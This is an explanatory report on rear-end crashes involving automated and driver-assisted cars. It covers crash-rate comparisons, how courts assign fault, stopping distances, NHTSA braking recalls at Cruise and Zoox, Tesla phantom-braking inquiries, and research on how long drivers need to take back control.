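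Lacking mileage data, Jang compares how often automated cars hit others from behind with how often others hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, so the ratio is 1. For driverless cars from all companies, in crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the ratio was 0.121, or about one rear-end strike for every eight received. Excluding the company with the most crashes gave 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.45. The ratio could be low because automated cars seldom hit others or because others hit them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data favour the first explanation for Waymo, but the question is open for the other companies.

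### Four explanations for the early excess

The newer results do not contradict Goodall's. His study included contacts that did no damage and covered an earlier generation of test cars, mostly with a safety driver. Automated cars could have small bumps more often than human-driven ones without having serious rear-end crashes more often. Fuller reporting, denser traffic, more stopping, and harder or earlier braking are possible explanations for the excess in his data.

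Fuller reporting greatly increases raw counts. Companies reported 262 front-to-rear crashes of highly automated cars to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024, but Teoh and colleagues thought that a reasonable person might have reported only 53 of them to the police. Comparing all 262 with police records would therefore make the problem look about five times as large. Fuller reporting could explain some of the gap that Goodall found, but not most of it, because his human drivers did not have to report a crash for it to count. The programme that recorded those drivers identified crashes when sensors detected an unusual movement or the driver pressed a button, so it may have missed very gentle contacts that a company would have had to report.

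Denser traffic explains more. Human drivers in business and industrial areas were hit from behind about twice as often as human drivers overall, and twelve times as often as those in moderately built-up residential areas. Goodall concludes that Waymo's rate did not differ significantly from the rate for business areas. He says it lies within that group's confidence interval. Waymo's rate of 10.4 is actually above the upper limit of 9.4, but the two intervals overlap. So Waymo's test locations could account for most of its early excess.

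The same adjustment is not enough to explain Cruise's rate. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 33.5, is twice the top of the interval for human drivers in urban areas. But that urban benchmark is based on only about five crashes, and central San Francisco is denser than most places the programme would have classed as urban. Goodall says that without better data on minor crashes in large cities, he cannot rule out that Cruise's rate was due to its surroundings. Waymo's current figures account for surroundings better because the company weights the human benchmark by how much its cars drive in each part of a city.

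The third explanation is that automated cars stop where a human driver would not, such as by stopping completely at a stop sign or before turning right on a red light. A driver behind who expects the car to roll through may hit it. Goodall favours this explanation. When the automated cars were moving, others hit them 8.4 times per million miles, not significantly more than human drivers in urban areas (6.9) or business areas (6.5). When they were stopped, the rate was 8.9, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business areas. He infers that when and where the cars stop matters more than how they brake.

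That inference fits Waymo better than Cruise. Waymo's cars were stationary in 79 percent of their struck-from-behind crashes, compared with only 30 percent for Cruise's. Applied to the companies' overall rates, those percentages imply that Waymo's cars were struck from behind while moving about 2 times per million miles, which is below the human rate in business areas. The figure for Cruise is about 30, more than four times the human rate in urban areas. Most of Cruise's excess crashes therefore happened while its cars were moving, and unexpected stops cannot explain them unless the cars were still slowing down when they were hit.

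The comparison has two other problems. A car in heavy traffic spends more of each mile standing still, so it has more chances to be hit while stopped, even if it stops only in the usual places. And a car that brakes sharply, stops and is hit a moment later counts as stopped, although the braking may have caused the crash.

The human baseline is also questionable. In Goodall's data, only about 18 percent of the human-driven cars hit from behind were stationary. In the national police data that Jang used, 65 percent of human-driven cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 52 percent of automated ones. Police records contain more serious crashes, which may explain part of the gap between 18 and 65 percent, but its size suggests that the two sources define "stopped" differently. If Goodall's source recorded what the car was doing before the driver behind got into trouble,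 and the companies recorded what it was doing at impact, the contrast he found would partly reflect this difference in recording.

Braking is the last of the four explanations and the hardest to test. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) linked deceleration to 49 percent higher odds of a rear-end crash in automated mode, but found no such link when a person was driving. The proposed reason is that human drivers cannot always react in time when an automated car slows suddenly. But the study did not measure those drivers' reactions, and a link between slowing down and being hit does not show that the automated cars braked unusually hard.

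Waymo's descriptions suggest that ordinary braking accounts for many of these crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 14 actual rear-end collisions and two simulated ones, and in all but one of the 16 another vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic light, a sign or traffic ahead. In six of those, the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 6 mph at contact. The conclusion that the braking was ordinary depends heavily on the company's own description of it as gradual.

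Jang considered whether abrupt braking might be distorting the striking-to-struck ratio and found no sign of it, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary. This test is weak because a car that brakes too hard may well still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so abrupt braking might itself produce a low proportion of stationary cars.

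Researchers can adjust existing crash counts for differences in reporting and, with good local data, for traffic density. But they can't use the counts to reliably separate unexpected stops from hard braking, or to tell whether the car had a good reason for either. To do that, they would need to know how sharply automated and human-driven cars slow down in similar situations, what the cars were slowing down for, and how closely the vehicle behind was following.

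## Who is at fault when an automated car brakes and is rear-ended?

The people involved in a crash can often find out why an automated car braked, even though crash totals don't show it. Courts presume that the driver behind was careless unless someone produces evidence to the contrary.

### The presumption against the driver behind

Under Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the driver behind must normally stay far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and the driver in front must not brake hard without a compelling reason. US states also require drivers to keep a reasonable distance, and courts in many of them presume that a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead was negligent.

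The Florida Supreme Court explained how this presumption works in *Birge v. Charron* (2012, available on FindLaw). Crystal Charron was a passenger on a motorcycle behind Warren Birge's car. In the version of events most favourable to her, Birge was driving at 35 mph on a clear road when he slammed on his brakes for no reason. The motorcyclist, who had kept a reasonable distance, tried to avoid the car, and the motorcycle flipped and threw Charron onto the road. The trial judge ruled for Birge without a trial because the motorcycle was the rear vehicle. The Supreme Court held that a jury should decide the case.

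Florida courts presume that the following driver's negligence was the sole cause of a rear-end crash, because the driver in front usually cannot see what happened behind and so has little evidence to offer. The presumption disappears once someone produces evidence from which a jury could find that the front driver was also negligent. The jury may still infer that the following driver was negligent, but it doesn't have to. It then divides the fault by percentage.

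This reasoning suits an automated car less well than a human driver. An ADS typically has rear-facing sensors, so the company running it can often show how close the other vehicle was and how fast it was approaching. The car's logs may also show why it braked, which is the evidence the following driver needs to defeat the presumption. But the company holds those logs, and the following driver may have to sue to see them.

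A sudden stop alone does not rebut the presumption. The law firm Tyson & Mendes lists three explanations that can rebut it in Florida. The vehicle ahead may have stopped abruptly and arbitrarily where nobody would expect it, or changed lanes unexpectedly. The following vehicle may have had a mechanical failure, such as brake failure. Or the vehicle ahead may have been standing somewhere illegal, and therefore unexpected. *The Front to Back of the Rear-End Rebuttable Presumption of Negligence*, from the law firm RumbergerKirk, gives the example of a driver who stops suddenly at an intersection because someone has run a red light. The presumption stands in that case because such a stop is not unexpected.

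New York is harder on the rear driver. In a case the New York Appellate Digest summarises, the rear driver said the car ahead had stopped for no apparent reason, with nothing slowing or stopping in front of it. The court held that this did not raise a question for trial about the rear driver's own liability. Such evidence may still support an argument that the front driver was partly at fault, which would reduce the damages.

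German courts treat a rear-end collision as prima facie proof that the driver behind was too close, too fast or too slow to react. The Federal Court of Justice held in December 2024 that this can apply even if a motorcyclist falls behind a hard-braking car without touching it, according to the headnote that Haufe publishes. But the courts often give the front driver a share:

- Amtsgericht München, Munich's local court, assigned 30 percent to a Mercedes driver who had braked for no reason at all.
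- A court in Brandenburg split the fault equally in 2016 after a truck ran into a car travelling at 38 km/h on a motorway without apparent reason, according to Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association.
- In 2022 the Hamburg Regional Court assigned 70 percent to a driver who had overtaken a truck, moved back into the right-hand lane and braked hard, as Deutscher Anwaltverein also reports.

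The Hamburg case bears most directly on automated cars because the driver said a defect had made the car brake so hard. The court replied that a car whose brakes fail on a motorway is an extreme operating hazard. An operating hazard is the danger a vehicle creates simply by being in use, and under German law the vehicle's keeper can be liable for it without having been careless. Blaming the car is therefore a poor defence in Germany, at least against the driver behind.

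### How much distance is enough?

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, when the one in front brakes. The driver of the car behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s². That car covers 30 metres before its brakes come on and another 33 metres while stopping (20² ÷ (2 × 6)), so it needs 63 metres to stop.

If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it stops in 25 metres. The car behind takes about 38 metres more to stop, so it needs a gap of at least that length. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², it travels 67 metres, further than the car behind. The car behind still needs some space because it keeps getting closer, even after it starts to brake, until it has slowed to the front car's speed. That takes three seconds from when the front car begins braking, and the gap shrinks by about 7 metres, so a 20-metre gap is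 easily enough.

| Front car's braking | Its stopping distance | Gap the follower needs | Result if the gap is 20 m |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3 m/s² | 67 m | 7 m | No collision |
| 3.9 m/s² (0.4 g) | 51 m | 13 m | No collision |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 30 m | Collision at a closing speed of 20 mph |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 38 m | Collision at a closing speed of 31 mph |

A 20-metre gap at this speed is one second of travel, which is close but common in traffic. A driver who follows that closely will avoid a collision as long as the cars ahead brake gently. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the driver cannot brake hard enough after the 1.5 seconds to avoid hitting it.

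Both drivers can therefore be at fault for the same crash. There would have been no collision if the follower had stayed 38 metres back, or if the front car had braked at 3 m/s². The short gap and the hard braking were each necessary for the crash, so a jury has to decide whether each was also careless. If a child had run into the road, braking at 8 m/s² was right and only the follower was careless, but if the road was empty, both drivers were careless.

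Even a driver who keeps a good distance may not have enough room to stop. By the same calculation, a driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 58 metres instead of 38. The follower also does not always choose the gap, because another car can change lanes into it and suddenly make it unsafe.

### A pedestrian in Denver and a lane change on the Bay Bridge

Most crashes of this kind raise no difficult question about the software. In August 2026, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo in Denver. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported Waymo's account that its car had been yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. If Waymo's account is right, its car had a good reason to slow down, and a civil court would probably reach the same conclusion as the police. But the citation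 concerns only the distance the human driver kept, so it would have been just as valid if the Waymo had braked harder than it needed to for the pedestrian.

The speed of the car behind can also matter more than anything the automated car does. In May 2024 a car rear-ended a Waymo that a test driver was supervising on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, according to The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots. The highway patrol thought speed was a factor but could not say which vehicle was at fault.

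Surveillance video obtained by The Intercept (2023) shows a Tesla Model S moving into the far-left lane of the San Francisco Bay Bridge on 24 November 2022 and braking abruptly. Eight vehicles crashed and nine people were injured, including a two-year-old. The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had malfunctioned, Claims Journal (2022) reported. He said he had been travelling at about 55 mph when the car slowed for no reason he could see, and that he felt the first impact at about 20 mph.

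Here the police blamed the car in front. They reported that the Tesla changed lanes unsafely and then slowed to a stop in the path of the next car, whose driver did not have enough time to react. The Tesla's lane change had created the short gap between the two cars. In Florida, too, an unexpected lane change can defeat the presumption against the rear driver. No car had cut in directly ahead of the drivers further back, so a court would have to look separately at how much distance each of them had kept.

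The police could not verify whether FSD was on, but said that if it had malfunctioned, the driver should have overridden it, because it was a Level 2 system. Citing federal data released later, McFarland reported in *Tesla-induced pileup involved driver-assist tech, government data reveals* that driver assistance had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash and that the car had slowed to 7 mph.

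That makes the driver's account more credible, but it does not show that the software changed lanes or applied the brakes. He could have done either himself during those 30 seconds. KTVU's *Tesla full self-driving system put to the test after Bay Bridge crash* reports that several Tesla owners and experts suggested human error may have played a part. The station also had an owner drive a Model 3 with FSD through the same spot. Whatever the result, one drive in a different model weeks or months later is weak evidence of what the Model S did. The Model S's own record of brake, pedal and steering inputs would be far better evidence.

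### The braking recalls at Cruise and Zoox

In the disputed crashes of driverless-taxi companies, investigators knew that the software had braked. They disagreed with the companies about whether it mattered.

NHTSA began investigating Cruise in December 2022. The notice that opened the case, *Autonomous Driving System* (2022), describes three crashes in which the software braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and that road user then hit the back of the car. All three cars had a safety driver on board. NHTSA was also looking at Cruise cars that had stopped and become stuck in traffic, and said that both problems turned the cars into "unexpected roadway obstacles".

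Braking is a strange response to danger from behind, because it closes the gap faster. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gave three explanations. The software could wrongly predict the path of the vehicle or cyclist behind. The car's sensors could become less precise when something was very close. Or the software could react mistakenly to a perceived risk ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind.

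NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators. According to its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the case, Cruise's software had commanded 7,632 hard-braking events. These were not necessarily errors, because NHTSA counted every event that passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. NHTSA found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

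Cruise recalled the software on all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024, at NHTSA's request, but said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. It counted eight crashes that might be related, not ten. It also told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. The recall report gives no figures for that comparison, and the result would depend heavily on which human braking Cruise counted as unexpected. NHTSA's total can't be used to check the claim either, because it includes justified braking.

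The Zoox case began with two motorcycle crashes in April 2024. Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, was testing cars with safety drivers on board. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. These descriptions come from the chronology Zoox filed with its recall. Riding between lanes is legal in California, so the San Francisco rider was not necessarily breaking a rule by being there.

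In both crashes, the car braked for someone who was not ahead of it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), a letter to Zoox, raises the concern that people behind the car may be "unable to reasonably anticipate or react to" the braking. A driver who sees a pedestrian step out can guess that the car ahead will stop, but would not expect a Zoox to stop for a cyclist who was already alongside it.

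NHTSA also asked Zoox to count the times its software had braked harder than 0.4 g. In the example above, an attentive driver would need only 13 metres to cope with braking at that rate, so most of these events should be harmless to anyone following at a sensible distance. The agency used the threshold to find cases worth examining, and its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes only four collisions partly to Zoox. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused an injury. Zoox updated the software in 2024 and recalled it on 258 vehicles in March 2025.

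Zoox, like Cruise, had argued that there was no defect. It said that the crashes were of low severity, that the same circumstances were unlikely to arise again, and that neither problem had recurred since April 2024. This is some evidence that the update worked, though a test fleet this small would have few such encounters anyway.

### Why NHTSA can find a defect when the follower is at fault

A court might well have held some of the people who hit these cars mostly responsible, but that would not have prevented a recall. Cruise described the risk as being hit by a "close-following road user", which sounds like someone who broke a traffic rule.

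The presumption against the following driver helps a court decide who pays for one crash, whereas NHTSA looks at the risk from a whole type of vehicle. Every vehicle has to operate in traffic where some people tailgate, so a car that occasionally brakes hard for no reason will eventually do so with someone too close behind it. That person may deserve a ticket, but they may also be a motorcyclist who is badly enough hurt to need hospital care, and the crash would not have happened if the software had worked properly.

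NHTSA can press a company to correct the software on its whole fleet, but it has no similar remedy for careless drivers. When a software update removes a danger at little cost, the agency has little reason to care whether a jury would have put 20 or 80 percent of the fault on the company. A recall therefore does not prove that the company was liable for any particular crash.

Cruise's comparison with human drivers is a serious objection, since a regulator that demanded fewer needless stops than humans make could slow the spread of a safer car. But a car can be safer than a human driver overall and still have a fault worth repairing. The harder problem is that software made less ready to brake will sometimes fail to brake for a real hazard. Ford's cruise control, which does not slow for stationary vehicles at high speed, involves the same trade-off. In its closing documents, NHTSA reports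 fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates at both companies, but not how the updates affected braking for real hazards.

### Phantom braking without a crash

NHTSA's inquiry into phantom braking by Teslas ended without a recall. The agency opened it in February 2022 after complaints from owners rose, and it eventually covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, says owners typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

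NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates and identified no collisions. It concluded that the gaps to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. That is plausible. If the following driver reacts and brakes as in the earlier example, the gap shrinks by 2 to 16 metres, depending on how much speed the Tesla loses and how suddenly. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 31 metres, so only someone much closer, slower to react or in a vehicle with weaker brakes would hit the Tesla.

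Some of the data fitted a change Tesla made in mid-2021, when it stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone. In early 2022, Tesla released updates meant to reduce unexpected braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity had increased complaints, so some of the fall may reflect fading attention, but a drop this large probably also reflects better software.

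NHTSA stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. The braking that owners reported was real and differed from the braking at Cruise and Zoox mainly in its results. If two cars braked the same way on the same road, only the one being tailgated would produce the kind of evidence that leads to a recall.

The inquiry also left out many Teslas, including the 2021 Model S in the Bay Bridge crash, so that crash does not contradict the finding of no collisions.

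### Two Teslas that had stopped on freeways

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semitrailer truck tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, hit a guardrail and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second truck, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

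Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford F-350 pickup hit another 2020 Tesla Model 3 that had stopped on the eastbound Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. The Tesla's driver died in this crash too. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes both crashes. Gizmodo notes that early news reports of them did not mention driver assistance.

The connection with driver assistance comes from Electrek, which compared local news reports with the crash reports that Tesla has to file with NHTSA. Tesla withholds the narrative of nearly every crash as confidential but discloses the city, month, model and time. Electrek accepts a match only if the place, vehicle, time and fatal outcome agree and no other crash that month fits, according to its article *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek often criticizes Tesla, but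 the method is sound, and a second 2020 Model 3 is unlikely to have been in a fatal crash on the same road within minutes of the first.

For both crashes, Tesla reported driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", the car as "Stopped" and its speed as 0 mph. This is strong evidence that the cars were stationary and that a Level 2 system had been on shortly before impact, but it does not show that the system had stopped them. The engagement entry covers the 30 seconds before a crash, and the visible fields do not show how long either car had been stationary. If it was several minutes, the entry does not show whether the system was on when the car slowed down. Tesla also withheld the software version, so the public cannot tell whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

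Phantom braking is one possible explanation, and Electrek calls it the obvious suspect. But the owners who complained to NHTSA described cars that slowed briefly and kept moving. A complete stop would be unusual unless the driver failed to press the accelerator. Electrek also mentions a medical emergency. Tesla designs its Level 2 systems to slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings, so a car with an unconscious driver might stop in its lane as intended. The driver might also have stopped deliberately, though pressing the brake pedal normally switches the system off, or the car might have broken down.

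Each explanation would lead to a different dispute about fault. After phantom braking, a claimant could allege a defect in how the software detects obstacles. After a medical emergency, the driver might have done nothing wrong, and the claimant would argue that Tesla should have designed the car to pull over instead of stopping in a live lane. In Florida, at least, the law would not simply presume in either case that the truck or pickup driver was to blame, because an unexpected stop on a highway can defeat that presumption.

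Following distance may also have been irrelevant. A driver travelling at 65 mph who comes upon a stationary car needs about 114 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before, and a loaded truck needs more. So a court would ask how far away the Tesla could be seen in the dark, whether its hazard lights were on, and whether the drivers behind were paying attention. Tesla told NHTSA that it holds data from the Florida car's event recorder and its wireless reports, and according to Electrek it also has video from Mesa. Those records could show when each car began to slow, what it had detected, and whether its driver was still responding.

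## How much time does a person need to take back control?

If a system hands back control just before a crash, it is fair to blame the driver only if the driver had time to respond. In experiments, people take a little under three seconds on average to start steering or braking after an alert, but some take much longer. Even a quick response may come too late, because the car keeps moving while the driver works out what to do, and then it needs room to stop.

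### The steps of a takeover

Suppose an ADS on a motorway sounds an alert while the person in the driving seat is reading on a phone. The person has to notice the alert, look up, understand what is happening on the road, and choose whether to brake or steer. They also have to put down the phone and move their hands and feet to the controls. Then they have to carry out the manoeuvre well, since a panicked swerve can send the car into another lane or a barrier.

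Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert, or from the appearance of a hazard if there is no alert, to the driver's first deliberate input. That input is generally defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*). The measurement therefore stops before the car has slowed or turned much.

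The time budget is the time from the alert until the car would hit something or reach the limit of what the system can handle. It has to cover both the takeover time and the manoeuvre that follows. Drivers with a smaller time budget tend to respond sooner, but in several experiments they braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time may therefore indicate an emergency rather than a safe takeover.

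### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In urgent situations, which mostly meant eight seconds or less before a collision, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

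Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which is the best way to isolate the effect of each one.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---:|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Having had one's eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
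| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| An audible alert, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible alerts each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of traffic is especially uncertain, because *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times.

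Many experiments probably underestimate how long drivers need to take over, because people get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, but a driver in a real emergency may never have had to take over before. The averages also leave out participants who did not respond at all, who are the most likely to crash.

However, almost all the studies used driving simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. If these were trained test drivers, as seems likely, they were probably watching for trouble, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is reading or half asleep would take over.

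An average is a poor guide to how much time a system should allow, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to begin responding, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common when a few values are very high, about one driver in 20 would have needed seven seconds or more. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could perhaps have responded faster.

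Researchers often test a time budget of seven seconds, but the budgets they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. From a selection of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over and that the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds. They argue that a system should predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. If an alert comes very early, drivers who see nothing wrong may dismiss it as a false alarm.

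### From seconds to metres

UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. At 30 m/s, or about 67 mph, a car travels 300 metres in that time. The table is based on a car that keeps its speed until the driver brakes and then slows at 6 m/s², the same firm braking as in the earlier examples. Stopping at that rate takes another 75 metres.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Warning needed to stop before a stationary obstacle |
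|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 s | 30 m | 105 m | 3.5 s |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 120 m | 4.0 s |
| 2.7 s | 81 m | 156 m | 5.2 s |
| 7 s | 210 m | 285 m | 9.5 s |
| 10 s | 300 m | 375 m | 12.5 s |

A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds therefore needs about five seconds of warning to stop. Steering around the obstacle may take less room, but only if the next lane is free. With one second of warning, the average driver hits the obstacle at full speed. Even a driver who brakes after 0.69 seconds, the shortest average that Zhang and colleagues found, has only about 9 metres left to slow down and hits the obstacle at about 63 mph instead of 67.

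Some cars give even less warning than that. For *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested two cars with Level 2 systems on a closed track in China. Neither car asked the driver to take over. On fast curves, their lane-departure warnings came about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds before the car left its lane, and lane-keeping switched off as soon as the warning sounded.

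Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to respond to a hazard ahead. They added Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds to the 1.40 seconds that their own two test drivers typically left before a collision when the car had not recognised an obstacle. This minimum is probably too low, because many people take longer than the average, and the test drivers were young and experienced, knew the test procedure and mostly travelled at only 60 km/h.

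### Why hands on the wheel do not show readiness

Most takeover research concerns Level 3 systems or higher, where the person may look away until an alert sounds. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already, so the time available should be counted from when the hazard becomes visible, whether or not the car gives a warning. Some cars check that drivers are supervising by detecting whether their hands are on the steering wheel.

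*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study by Volvo researchers, describes track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. In two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, the vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the system ignored. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminded drivers who looked away, 21 of the 76 (28 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object.

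Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. The test car was a Volvo XC90 travelling at up to 70 km/h, and a hidden operator in the back seat simulated the automation. The object first came into view when the car was about 11 seconds away, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared when the car was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the other 46 did not. The requirement made no difference to when drivers reacted, steered or braked, and the two groups crashed at similar rates.

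Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to do anything. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the crash, so some drivers may have reported high trust to explain the crash to themselves. The crashes themselves are stronger evidence that a driver can look at a hazard, hold the wheel and still not be ready to take over.

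The sensors are also imperfect. Tesla's system detected hands by the turning force, or torque, that the driver applied to the wheel. A driver can apply torque without looking at the road, so the NTSB calls it a poor substitute for measuring attention. The sensor can also miss the driver's hands. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers describe being warned to put their hands on the wheel when they were already holding it.

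On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, before it hit a fire truck that was blocking the lane with its lights flashing. According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the driver said he had been touching the wheel with his hand on his knee while he drank coffee and ate a bagel. In 29 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected his hands for only 78 seconds, and not at all in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. At low speed, this version of Autopilot waited ten minutes before giving a warning.

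The vehicle ahead changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash. Autopilot then accelerated from about 21 mph towards its set speed of 80 mph. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, and the Tesla hit the fire truck at about 31 mph.

Nobody could have made good use of that half-second, in which the car travelled less than 7 metres. But three seconds before impact, the truck was about 35 metres away. A driver who saw it then and took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped in about 27 metres, even with the car accelerating during that time. The NTSB's probable cause included the driver's inattention, his overreliance on the system, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

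### Late disengagement and visible hazards

Culver City was one of 16 crashes at emergency or roadwork scenes that NHTSA examined early in its Autopilot investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, on average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact". That left the driver with no useful time to take back control. NHTSA did not explain what ended Autopilot's control in each case. It could have been automatic emergency braking, which intervened in about half the crashes, or a driver's last-moment input. The late disengagement has also led to suspicion that it keeps crashes out of the statistics.

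In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the hazard was visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 30 m/s, a car travels 240 metres in that time, twice the distance an attentive driver needs to stop. Drivers using a Level 2 system are supposed to watch the road throughout, so whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash should be judged from when the hazard became visible. Counting from the disengagement instead would suggest that the driver had no chance. The time available does not explain why so many drivers were not paying attention.

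NHTSA had further data for 11 of the crashes, presumably not including Culver City. The cars had detected hands on the wheel in all 11, but none of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Most of the drivers had been meeting the system's requirements for attention, since nine had received no visual or audible alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine had received none at all during their final stretch on Autopilot.

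When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it had a much larger sample. Its detailed analysis included 143 frontal crashes, and for 109 of them it could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 300 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 150 to 300 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 60 to 150 m |
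| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 60 m |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes, or 54 percent. In that time, an attentive driver who began braking after 1.5 seconds could have stopped from 67 mph, even for a stationary obstacle. In many of the next 42 crashes, where the hazard was visible for less time, the driver could have stopped or at least hit the obstacle much more slowly. In the last eight, it was visible so briefly that even an attentive driver might only have reduced the damage.

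Few drivers used much of the time they had to brake or steer. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

NHTSA studied crashes, so its sample leaves out everyone who braked in time. Its data show that inattention was common in these crashes, but not how often Autopilot users are inattentive, and the 82 percent figure is not the share of users who would fail to respond to a hazard. The Volvo experiments included both drivers who hit the object and drivers who avoided it, and 72 percent avoided it.

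### Switching off the steering without noticing

Turning the wheel with enough force switches off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, but leaves the cruise control on, so it may feel as if Autopilot is still driving. In the 55 crashes of this kind that NHTSA analysed in detail, drivers had little time to notice the change. In 43 of them, the car left its lane and crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autopilot by steering.

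When a car stops steering itself, even a small error in direction can take it to the edge of its lane before the driver responds. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At 30 m/s and one degree off course, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the lane line in 1.6 seconds. Drivers in experiments take longer than that on average to respond to an alert, and here the driver must first notice that the car has stopped steering.

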